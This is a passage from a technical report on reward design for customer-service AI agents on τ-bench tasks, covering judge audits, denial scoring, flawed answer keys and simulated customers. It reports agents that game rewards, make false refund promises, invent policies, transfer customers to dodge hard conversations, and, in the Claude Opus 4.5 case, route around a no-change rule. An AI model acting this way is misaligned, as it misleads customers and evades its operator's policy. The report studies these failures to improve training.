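| The customer agreed after seeing the details | Code looks for the reservation and price, and a judge checks that the summary was clear |
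| The agent invented no rules and made no unprompted offers | A judge, quoting the message |

The trainer can combine the results as

r = u(1 − wm) − λv

where u, v and λ are the success, violation count and penalty from earlier, m is the weighted share of judge items that the agent failed, and w is the most that the judge can take away. In this design the judge can lower the reward for a success, but a polite conversation can't earn back what a forbidden write has lost.

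As with lookup bonuses, a small w doesn't guarantee a small influence, because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues leave out the division, so a small deduction has only a small effect. If four rollouts all succeed and the judge deducts 0.3 from one of them, that rollout's advantage is −0.225 instead of −1.73. However, omitting the division hurt results in the *GDPO* experiments.

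Without a gold final state, the judge would also have to decide whether the agent completed the task, and its leniency would matter much more. Im suggests a less laborious substitute, specifying whether each type of request should end in a write. If eligibility depends on the customer's record, someone would have to specify this for each case.

### Auditing the judge

A simulation labels forbidden writes automatically, so a trainer can measure how many of them a judge would approve. For violations in what the agent says, people have to label real conversations or insert known violations into clean ones. For instance, a trainer could add an invented 48-hour cancellation window to a correct denial and see whether the judge flags it.

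The sample that people review must include conversations that the judge approved. Pisupati and colleagues had people review only the errors that judges flagged, which measures false alarms but not missed errors. In the *CXBench* review, 95 percent of the conversations that the judge marked as failing did contain a violation, but the expert also found violations in 10 of the 33 conversations that the judge had approved.

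A small sample can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that catches 11 out of 11 violations could still miss almost a quarter of violations overall. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent, a trainer needs to test it on 59 labeled violations and see it catch them all. Each important kind of violation needs its own sample, because a judge may be good at spotting false promises but poor at spotting missing disclosures.

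An audit also becomes outdated as the agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four judges on 155 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and found that the error rates of all four depended on which of two agents they were judging. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between the agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the final-state reward ignores. For a compliance reward, the penalty might have been justified, but only a label for the procedure itself could settle that.

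In coding tasks, Li found that judges accepted more of the failed solutions when a more capable agent had written them. Correcting a new agent's scores with error rates measured on its predecessor raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. None of these agents had trained against the judges. Such training directly rewards an agent for producing failures the judge misses, and Li cites earlier work in which optimizing against a fixed reward model eventually lowered the true reward while the measured reward kept rising.

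A trainer should therefore repeat the audit at intervals on conversations from the current agent, and stop training if the judge's scores rise while the human labels don't improve. The annotators in *Counsel* spent about 20 minutes on each retail conversation, so auditing 100 conversations would take one person about 33 hours.

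## How should the reward treat the way a denial is delivered?

An agent that correctly refuses the forbidden cancellation can still mislead or insult the customer. Delivery covers what the agent tells the customer about the decision and what it does next, such as transferring them to a human. Comparing databases can't distinguish good delivery from bad.

### What a well-delivered denial contains

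| Part | In the running example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| True reason | The customer booked four days ago | Required fact, plus a judge to confirm that the agent used it correctly |
| Right policy clause | The rule on cancellations, not the one on flight changes | Judge, quoting the clause |
| Allowed alternative | A flight change, if the fare permits one | Judge, with a list from the task's author |
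| No false promise | No refund "later" or "from another team" | Database comparison for changes the agent says it has made, a judge for promises about the future |
| No invented rule | No 48-hour cancellation window | Judge, with the policy text |
| Transfer only where the policy calls for one | No transfer | Program, from the list of tool calls |
| Respectful tone | No blame for changing plans | Judge |

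Some true reasons for a denial are confidential, so a task's author should list which facts the agent may give as a reason. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for a referral program whose records show how much a user will earn for inviting a friend. The program's rules forbid telling the friend that amount, even though it is accurate.

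The rubric needs a similar list of alternatives the agent may offer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of the wording in chatbot refusals, puts useful substitutes in the same category as phrases that only signal willingness to help with something else. A rubric has to separate them, or the agent can earn credit by ending every denial with "Is there anything else I can do?" The list also settles disputed cases, such as whether the agent may suggest upgrading to business class and then cancelling. It should exclude compensation that the customer hasn't asked for, because the airline policy forbids offering it.

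The transfer check matters because an agent can easily avoid a difficult conversation by handing the customer to a human. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained a food-delivery service agent on a small set of corrected mistakes. With preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the agent learned to transfer customers immediately and passed only 15.1 percent of simulated cases. The agent trained with the paper's preferred method passed 94.1 percent.

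Stoianov and colleagues limit this shortcut by giving no reward for a transfer unless the customer's last message asks for a human or the conversation seems to require no lookup. In a simulation, the task's author can instead record whether the policy calls for a transfer.

### Scoring two denials

The sample rubric below has three conditions that a denial must meet before delivery counts at all:

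- The database matches the gold final state.
- The agent made no transfer that the policy doesn't call for.
- The agent neither claimed nor promised a change that won't happen.

Five items then determine the delivery score:

| Item | Weight | Curt denial | Warm denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the deciding fact from the record | 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
| Cites the rule that applies | 0.2 | Pass | Fail |
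| Invents no rule or exception | 0.2 | Pass | Fail |
| Names an allowed alternative, or says there is none | 0.2 | Fail | Fail |
| Acknowledges the customer's situation without blame | 0.1 | Fail | Pass |

The curt denial reads, "No. You booked on May 11. After 24 hours we can't cancel an uninsured economy ticket unless we cancel the flight." The warm one reads, "I'm so sorry, changing plans is stressful. You booked on May 11, so I can't cancel this myself, but our refunds team makes exceptions and you'll have your money back within a week."

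Both denials leave the reservation untouched and mention the booking date, so a final-state reward with that date as the required fact gives each of them 1. The rubric can use the earlier formula r = u(1 − wm), where u is now 1 only if the denial meets all three conditions, m is the total weight of the failed items, and w is the most that poor delivery can subtract from the reward. With w = 0.3, the curt denial has m = 0.3 and earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The warm denial earns 0 because it promises a refund that the customer will not receive.

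Without the condition on promises, the warm denial would earn 0.82, only slightly less than the curt one. A false promise is more serious than a lapse in tone because the customer leaves believing the airline has granted the request. They may then miss the chance to change the flight.

Scoring delivery also restores a training signal on tasks where every rollout correctly denies the request. But after group normalization, even a tiny deduction for tone can affect training as much as the penalty for a forbidden write.

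Judges don't assess delivery accurately enough to justify rewarding small differences in it. Stoianov and colleagues built a judge for faults such as asking needless questions or ignoring a customer's frustration. On 270 held-out responses, the judge caught 75 percent of the faults that most annotators agreed on, but 35 percent of its flags were wrong. A trainer could therefore treat delivery scores within 0.05 of each other as ties.

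### Why delivery should count only after a correct decision

Adding the simulated customer's rating of the conversation to the reward would partly reward the agent for giving in, because customers who get what they want tend to give higher ratings.

Suppose the reward is 0.4 for a correct final database plus 0.6 times a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. The satisfaction scores are hypothetical.

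| Conduct | Satisfaction | Satisfaction always added | Added only if the database is correct | Added only if there is also no false promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the forbidden refund | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Denies and explains well | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Denies curtly | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Denies but promises a refund later | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

In the third column, the forbidden refund earns more than the well-explained denial. If these four rollouts formed a group, the well-explained denial would receive an advantage of −0.32, so training would discourage it. When the two weights add up to 1, the refund earns more whenever the satisfaction weight times the gap in satisfaction exceeds the decision weight. With a gap of 0.7, that happens when the satisfaction weight is above about 0.59.

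Giving satisfaction a smaller weight doesn't remove the problem. If all four rollouts in a group make the forbidden refund, their rewards differ only in satisfaction, and training reinforces the refund that pleased the customer most. If satisfaction counts only when the decision is correct, all four earn 0 and the group has no effect on training.

The fourth column shows why checking the database isn't enough. The agent that promises a later refund leaves the database correct, and the customer is happy because they don't yet know the promise is false. A simulated customer never finds out, because the conversation ends before the refund is due.

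### What carries over from refusal training in chatbots

OpenAI faced a related problem when training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that takes refusal style into account. A language model estimates the probability that each of several simple statements about a response is true, such as "it contains a short apology," "it refuses," or "it criticizes the user." The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from an ordinary reward model, which measures helpfulness.

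For each request that the chatbot should refuse, the researchers generated one ideal refusal, two with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that the ideal refusal got the highest total reward, followed by the faulty refusals and then the forbidden content. When the chatbot should help, even a polite refusal ranks last.

In human evaluations, the resulting model avoided forbidden content in 97.3 percent of responses and avoided refusing legitimate requests in 97.0 percent. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100 and 84.7 percent on the same two measures. However, the grader needed to be large. Its average accuracy on the statements ranged from 44 to 94 percent across four sizes, and with mid-sized graders the trained model's refusal style got worse.

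The ranking carries over to customer service, because a rude but correct denial should still earn more than a polite but forbidden refund. The ideal refusal does not carry over, because Mu and colleagues wanted a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, whereas an airline customer needs to know which rule applies and what they can still do. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level severity scale on which a refusal that cites policy counts as harsher than a plain one. Using that scale to train a customer-service agent would penalize the agent for explaining the decision.

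In 2025, OpenAI began rewarding helpful alternatives as well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is

r = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe response earns 0 however helpful it is. A safe one can earn a high score either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

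Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training in two models that were otherwise trained alike. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's responses safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model, so rewarding explanations and alternatives did not make the model less safe. The reviewers also found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

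Multiplication prevents good delivery from compensating for a bad decision, but the formula needs two changes for business denials. First, it needs to limit the penalty for poor delivery, because a curt refusal scores near 0 on helpfulness and would earn about as much as a forbidden refund. The sample rubric lets delivery take away at most 30 percent. Second, it needs the final-state check to establish that the denial was correct, because a wrongful denial that is safe, well explained and offered with attractive alternatives could otherwise earn a high reward.

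### Experiments with style, empathy and satisfaction

Stoianov and colleagues came closest to testing delivery rewards in customer service. Their agent answers questions about referral bonuses and can look up records but not change them. An earlier reward combined factual accuracy with coverage of the verified facts in a human operator's reply. In one experiment, they replaced coverage with a score that combined two measures. Similarity to a template for good replies, including structure, detail and tone, was weighted at 70 percent, and how well the reply addressed the customer's need at 30 percent.

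The trained agent addressed the customer's need in 72.4 percent of cases, up from 59.1 percent. But the share of its answers with unsupported claims, distortions or rule violations rose from 17.2 to 23.5 percent. The loss of the coverage reward may explain part of that rise.

They also tested the style-trained agent on live customers against their final version, which put more weight on accuracy.

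| | Style-trained agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by a judge comparing replies with the templates, ties excluded | 74.2% | 25.8% |
| Conversations closed without a human | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Reviewed conversations with a critical error | 2.8% | 0.9% |

The final agent's reward instead assessed delivery with yes-or-no checks. Support-quality staff reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned the recurring faults into checks, such as whether the agent had ignored a customer's frustration or failed to say when a bonus would arrive. They kept the ten checks that their agent failed often, and more often than human operators did.

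Replacing a general compliance score with these checks for specific faults and a penalty for missing the customer's need raised the share of responses that met that need from 60.5 to 70.5 percent. It also lowered the share with unsupported claims or similar faults from 12.3 to 8.1 percent. Rewarding resemblance to a good reply improved one of these measures but worsened the other.

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, found that a judge scoring conversation quality can miss false promises. They trained ByteDance's service agent with judge rewards that included conversation quality (which covers empathy) and policy compliance. After the first stage of training, the agent told a customer who was missing an app feature about a nonexistent "system policy" and guaranteed that risky workarounds would succeed.

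The second stage added a penalty for business risks such as overcommitting. Without it, the rate of such risks was 16.2 percent instead of 8.7 percent, but the conversation score barely changed (4.01 versus 4.03 out of 5), so a trainer watching only that score would have missed the difference. The risk rates come from cases chosen for their difficulty, and the penalty uses the same detection criteria as the test, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

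*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* provides the most direct evidence on satisfaction. It trained agents to settle food-delivery complaints, using the simulated customer's final satisfaction as the main reward. A judge also scored each turn for qualities such as empathy and compliance, and the agent was penalized for issuing a voucher. The goal was to issue vouchers in no more than 30 percent of conversations.

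| Training of the 7-billion-parameter agent | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Penalty adjusted during training | 2.74 | 30.8% |

Without a penalty, the agent gave away more, as the reward calculation predicts, but its customers were no happier than those of the agent with the adjusted penalty. An agent can therefore apparently raise satisfaction by handling the conversation better. However, the target limits only how many vouchers the agent issues, so an agent could meet it while giving every voucher to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

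Trainers can also teach tone before reinforcement learning, without rewarding it. Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite an agent's recorded messages using phrasing from human staff in matching situations. The software kept every action, tool result and assignment of responsibility fixed, and restored the original conversation if a rewrite failed its checks. The researchers excluded empty apologies from the examples and did not treat low satisfaction alone as evidence of a mistake.

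After five more rounds of training on confirmed mistakes, customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below that of the commercial model they wanted to replace to 1.7 points above it. They did not measure how much the rewriting contributed.

None of these experiments studies denials separately. A direct way to do so would be to train the same agent on the same mix of allowed and forbidden requests, with and without the delivery items, and compare forbidden writes, wrongful denials and false promises. No published study appears to have done this, so the weights in the sample rubric are only a starting point.

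## What happens when the answer key or the simulated customer is wrong?

A final-state reward depends on the gold final state being right. If a task's author records a forbidden change as the correct outcome, training rewards the agent for breaking the policy and penalizes a correct denial. A compliant agent can also fail if the simulated customer departs from its script.

### A certificate that the policy forbids

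In one of the original τ-bench airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, so the agent should confirm the facts and issue nothing. But the answer key included a $150 certificate, according to an Amazon audit of the tasks reported in *SABER*.

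Suppose an agent attempts this task four times:

| Conduct | Reward, original key | Advantage | Reward, corrected key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the delay, issues nothing (each of two) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Issues a $150 certificate | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Issues a $100 certificate | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With the original key, the update discourages both correct denials and strongly reinforces the forbidden $150 certificate.

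The harm depends on how often the agent already breaks the rule. If it never issues the certificate, every rollout earns 0 and the task has no effect on training. Passing this task means breaking the policy. A filter that keeps only tasks the starting agent sometimes passes would therefore drop it if the agent always complies and keep it if the agent sometimes issues the certificate.

A violation penalty limits the damage if the policy checker covers the certificate rule. With r = u − λv and λ = 1, issuing the $150 certificate gets a reward of 0, the same as a correct denial. The denial gets a higher reward only if λ exceeds 1.

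### What the audits found

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from a university project on agent reliability, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the other 26 tasks, the problems include answer keys containing cancellations that the policy forbids, wrong passenger details, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

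In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 13 models to look for such faults. They first picked out tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the transcripts of failed runs and the answer key. The two models were to attribute a failure to the task only if the agent had complied with the policy, had reasonably met the customer's request, and had failed because of a fault in the task. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks.

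| Fault | Tasks | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key contradicts the policy | 9 | A cancellation when no permitted ground applies | Pays for a forbidden write |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The script doesn't specify which reservation to cancel | Depends on how the simulator reads the script |
| The database or grading is wrong | 8 | A birth date in the key differs from the one in the record | Can give 0 to a correct change |

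Of the nine keys that contradict the policy, five involve forbidden cancellations, three involve certificates like the one above, and one involves a forbidden change of destination.

Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. These figures imply that agents passed all five attempts on fewer than 2 percent of the faulty tasks. That rate is low partly because the search for faulty tasks started with those that agents nearly always failed.

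Auditors don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks and the Amazon team flagged 24, with 20 in common. Language models were more useful for picking out tasks to review than for deciding which were faulty. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but it also flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 others. These detection rates may be inflated, because the researchers had the models' flags before they made their own decisions.

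### What the corrected tasks changed

*SABER* estimates that errors in the original tasks capped scores at about 70 percent on airline tasks and 92 percent on retail tasks. The Amazon researchers also found that 31 of 50 airline scripts and 53 of 115 retail scripts had too little detail. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. The researchers corrected the keys, added detail to the scripts, and released the result as τ-Bench Verified.

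Anthropic separately corrected the airline tasks in τ²-bench, according to its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how both corrections changed airline scores.

| Model | Correction by | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Amazon | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Amazon | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | Amazon | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% |
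| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last to first among the three models Amazon tested, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had tied, ended up 10 points apart. (The system card also gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9 percent.) The clearer scripts probably account for some of the gains in Amazon's results, because they make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

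The March 2026 release of the benchmark includes more than 75 task fixes, according to a copy of the project's introduction, *tau2 bench*. The fixes correct answer keys, clarify instructions, remove impossible constraints, and add fallback behavior for the customer if the agent refuses.

Corrections can introduce new errors. In one airline task, a customer claims that someone approved their cancellation over the phone. The original key contained no cancellation, but *SABER* adds one and cites the customer's claim as the reason. The entry mentions no permitted ground for cancelling, so the new key appears to reward a write that the policy forbids. A trainer who adopts a corrected set should still check each write in its keys against the policy.

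### The Claude Opus 4.5 case

Some disputed answer keys don't clearly contradict the policy. The τ²-bench airline policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it allows customers to upgrade the cabin and to change flights on tickets in higher cabins. When asked to change a basic economy flight, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. In other runs it cancelled the reservation and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification.

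The answer key expected a refusal, so these runs failed. *Claude Opus 4.5*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying the runs were scored as failures because the benchmark had not anticipated this way of helping the customer. The system card is more critical and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It notes that the model seemed to act out of empathy, for example when a customer needed to travel after a death in the family.

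The Amazon audit, *SABER*, treats similar workarounds as compliant. In one of its answer keys, the agent upgrades a basic economy ticket to economy before changing the flight. Its policy summary for another task recommends cancelling and rebooking when a basic economy ticket can't be modified. An agent could therefore be rewarded on one version of the benchmark for conduct that fails on another.

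The reward can follow either the policy's wording or its author's expectation, and there is an argument for each. The argument for the wording is that the agent never sees the expectation. If training penalizes an upgrade followed by a flight change, the agent has to infer an unwritten rule, and it might infer one that is too broad, such as refusing all upgrades from basic economy. The argument for the expectation is that the operator wrote the rule for a purpose, and an agent rewarded for finding ways around one rule may look for ways around others.

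The operator can avoid this choice by making the policy's wording match the behavior it expects. When Anthropic added a statement that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using these routes. An operator might also decide that the routes are acceptable, since the customer pays for the upgrade. Either way, the trainer should clarify the policy text before writing the answer key to match. Leaving the task out of training until then is safer, because either key would teach a rule the operator hasn't chosen.

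### When the simulated customer departs from the script

Even with a correct key, the simulated customer can produce a false reward:

| Customer's error | What a compliant agent does | Reward | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a different permitted change | Makes that change | 0 | The agent did what the customer asked |
| Never confirms a permitted change | Leaves the database alone | 0 | The policy requires a confirmation |
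| Ends the conversation before the agent can make the change | Has no chance to act | 0 | The agent made no mistake |
| Ends the conversation before requesting a forbidden refund | Makes no change | 1 | An agent that would have granted the refund also earns 1 |

Kirgis and colleagues found tasks in which the simulated customer booked a new flight, confused the direction of a flight, or cancelled instead of asking for a certificate. Barres and colleagues audited the simulators for τ²-bench and found that common failures included ending too early and omitting constraints. They then patched the simulators to make them more reliable.

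Random errors of this kind matter most once the agent is good at a task. If the simulated customer spoils 5 percent of conversations and the agent handles the rest correctly, about a third of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one false failure. When a group contains exactly one, that rollout receives a large negative advantage even though the agent did nothing wrong.

Errors can also bias training. When an agent asks for confirmation, the simulated customer has another chance to change the request or leave. If asking makes a conversation 2 percentage points more likely to fail, a final-state reward favors agents that don't ask. A penalty for not asking has to be large enough to outweigh that difference.

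### How simulated customers compare with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 retail tasks. The agent was GPT-4o throughout. They then worked out who had caused the failure in 45 conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | Human customers |
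|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If training conversations resembled this sample, the reward would penalize the agent for the customer's mistake in two out of five failures. Human customers caused an even larger share of failures, by misunderstanding or following only part of their instructions. A more realistic simulator could therefore make the final-state reward less accurate, unless the scoring accounts for what the customer actually asked for.

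The simulator also affects how difficult a task appears. On tasks that GPT-4o never passed in five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of US participants. On tasks that it passed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39 percent. Five runs give a rough estimate, so chance could explain part of the gap on the tasks it never passed in simulation. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent when only the model playing the customer changed.

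Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates than people did. The simulators tended to volunteer more information at once, and they complained less when something went wrong. When playing a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people.

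An agent trained with such customers may get too little practice at sticking to a denial under pressure. Success rates can hide this weakness. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but on 13 sound airline tasks in which the customer is scripted to push for a forbidden change, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

Human ratings can't simply replace the answer key. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that earned 1. Some of this disagreement probably comes from wrong answer keys, since the study used the original tasks. But a customer may also be satisfied with a refund that the policy forbids, so these ratings don't measure compliance.

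### Repairing the tasks and the rollouts

The simplest repair is to remove faulty tasks, as Princeton HAL did when it kept 26 of the 50. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the check for newly generated tasks. A verifier agent receives the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details missing, and has to reach the gold final state by talking to the simulated customer. If the agent fails, the software regenerates the task, and after repeated failures it starts from a different sequence of tool calls.

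This check shows that an agent can reach the gold final state, but not that the policy allows it to. A key with a forbidden cancellation could pass, because the verifier gets hints to cancel. A denial task would pass even if the verifier did nothing. Running the policy checker on the gold write calls can catch the forbidden cancellation.

The second repair is to accept several outcomes. *SABER* lists alternative sequences of calls for some tasks. Many differ only in order, which rarely affects the final database, but others lead to different databases. For example, one booking may include either no checked bags or three free ones, and one retail cancellation may give either of two reasons. Each alternative must comply with the policy. If one leaves the database unchanged, the task also needs a required fact or reason, as a denial task does.

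A trainer can discard rollouts in which the simulated customer made a mistake. A judge can compare the customer's messages with the script and flag a changed request, a missing confirmation or an early ending. The trainer then removes the flagged rollouts before calculating the group's average reward, because giving them 0 would still penalize the agent for the customer's mistake.

The judge should review successful rollouts as well as failed ones. Otherwise it would remove false failures but keep false successes, such as a conversation in which the customer never made the forbidden request. It also has to consider why the customer departed from the script. If the customer withdrew the request because the agent gave the wrong fare, the agent caused the failure and the rollout should stay.

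Discarding many rollouts wastes computation, so it is better to improve the simulator as well, for example by fine-tuning it before training the agent. Prompting alone may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rates with the prompted simulator also moved further from its success rates with people.

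## What have training runs on airline and retail tasks achieved?

Training runs have raised open-weight models' pass rates on the τ²-bench airline tasks by about 15 percentage points or more, in one case to 82 percent. Most of these runs reward only the outcome of a conversation, and their headline results don't separate correct denials from completed changes.

At least three groups had published training results on this benchmark before April 2026, when Modecrua and colleagues presented theirs as the first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained agents on τ-bench tasks in *MUA-RL* (August 2025). Li, Inan and colleagues used a method called Simia in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (November 2025). Gao, Chen and colleagues published the most thorough study, *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, at the end of January 2026.

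Three other papers use different training methods. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on tasks built from lists of goals. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (RTI; Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had the agent correct its own failed rollouts during reinforcement learning.

### Scores before and after training

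The table gives pass^1 on τ²-bench in percent. All starting models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and "B" stands for billions of parameters. A dash means the run skipped that stage.

| Run | Starting model | Airline, before | Airline, after fine-tuning | Airline, after RL | Retail, before | Retail, after fine-tuning | Retail, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, MUA-RL | Qwen3, 32B | 23.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
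| Li and colleagues, Simia | Qwen3, 8B | 16.0 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-2507, 30B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 54.2 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-2507, 235B | 58.0 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 59.9 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, CoVe | Qwen3-2507, 4B | 25.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 55.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, CoVe, RL only | Qwen3-2507, 4B | 25.0 | – | 32.5 | 40.1 | – | 48.9 |
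| Hu and colleagues, Trajectory2Gym | Qwen3, 30B | 15.0 | 70.0 | – | 57.5 | 87.5 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary GRPO | Qwen3, 8B | 31.0 | – | 46.5 | 45.6 | – | 67.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, RTI | Qwen3, 8B | 31.0 | – | 56.0 | 45.6 | – | 73.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, RTI | Qwen3.5, 9B | 60.5 | – | 82.0 | 82.5 | – | 88.6 |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning added 9 to 14 points on airline tasks and 3.5 to 9 points on retail tasks in the MUA-RL run and both of Gao and colleagues' runs. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning also improved MUA-RL's 32B model, which reached 41.0 percent on airline tasks and 61.6 percent on retail tasks, more than fine-tuning alone achieved. For the 8B version, fine-tuning lowered the retail score from 41.0 to 31.4 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.8 percent.

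In other projects, fine-tuning produced most or all of the improvement. Simia's reinforcement learning stage added only 2.3 points on airline and 1.0 on retail. In the CoVe paper's results for the same two models, the gains are 0.5 points on airline and zero on retail, so the stage may have had no real effect. CoVe's best result, 43.0 percent on airline and 59.4 percent on retail, came from fine-tuning alone, and adding reinforcement learning made that model worse.

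Fine-tuning also remains competitive in recent work. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B over several rounds, generating new conversations to target the weaknesses that each round exposed. The model averaged 77.8 percent across τ²-bench and CAR-Bench.

### Where the tasks and answer keys came from

Zhao and colleagues trained on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the customer. The agent attempted each task 200 times, over 25 passes with eight rollouts each. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed the required-information check because they found it kept the model from learning correct tool use.

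Without that check, a silent agent earns full reward on every denial task. The agents used the transfer tool less as training went on, so they evidently did not learn to hand every customer to a human. But training used the uncorrected answer keys. Kirgis and colleagues found that nine of the 50 airline keys contradict the policy, so some of the training probably rewarded forbidden writes.

In Simia, OpenAI's o4-mini generates plausible tool results during the conversation, in place of a database, and then judges whether the agent succeeded. This saves the work of building an environment, but it leaves no final state to compare, so the reward depends on o4-mini's judgment.

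CoVe samples goals, such as cancelling a particular order, from a mock database. It replaces exact identifiers with vaguer descriptions, so the simulated customer asks about "the order with a blue shirt" instead of giving a number. A program then checks whether the agent met each goal and deducts points for operations that serve none of them. The design doesn't obviously allow for requests the agent should refuse, because the agent must achieve every goal. The customer's instructions mention that some requests may break policy, but tell the customer to keep pursuing them.

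### Generated tasks with forbidden requests

Gao and colleagues generate forbidden requests deliberately. Their system, EigenData, uses a series of language-model agents:

1. One agent draws up a customer, a situation and a policy rule to test.
2. Another writes the customer's request and instructions, which can include false claims or pressure.
3. A third calls the tools to confirm that the task has a valid solution.
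4. Two agents then act out the conversation as customer and service agent.
5. A validator rejects conversations with serious policy violations, invented data or unverified false claims, and a repair agent tries to fix them.
6. A final agent writes a program that scores future attempts at the task.

The system also revises its own prompts after reviewing small batches. To measure what each part contributes, the researchers fine-tuned an older 30B model on the resulting airline conversations. This raised its score from 38 to 56 percent, compared with 52 percent when experts designed the generation process. The score was 50 percent without validation and 44 percent without prompt revisions. Using four sets of prompts instead of 64 gave 42.5 percent, so variety mattered at least as much as validation.

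One published example combines three requests. A customer wants to cancel a trip because their plans changed. They also want compensation for another flight, falsely claiming that the airline cancelled it and that a supervisor approved $200. The third request is to pay for a new booking with two certificates, although the policy allows only one. The agent should cancel the trip, refuse the compensation and make the booking with one certificate.

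However, the cancellation looks doubtful. The expected solution justifies it by the customer's insurance, but insurance in τ²-bench covers health and weather, not a change of plans. Unless the policy allows the cancellation for another reason, this task rewards a forbidden database write as well as two correct denials.

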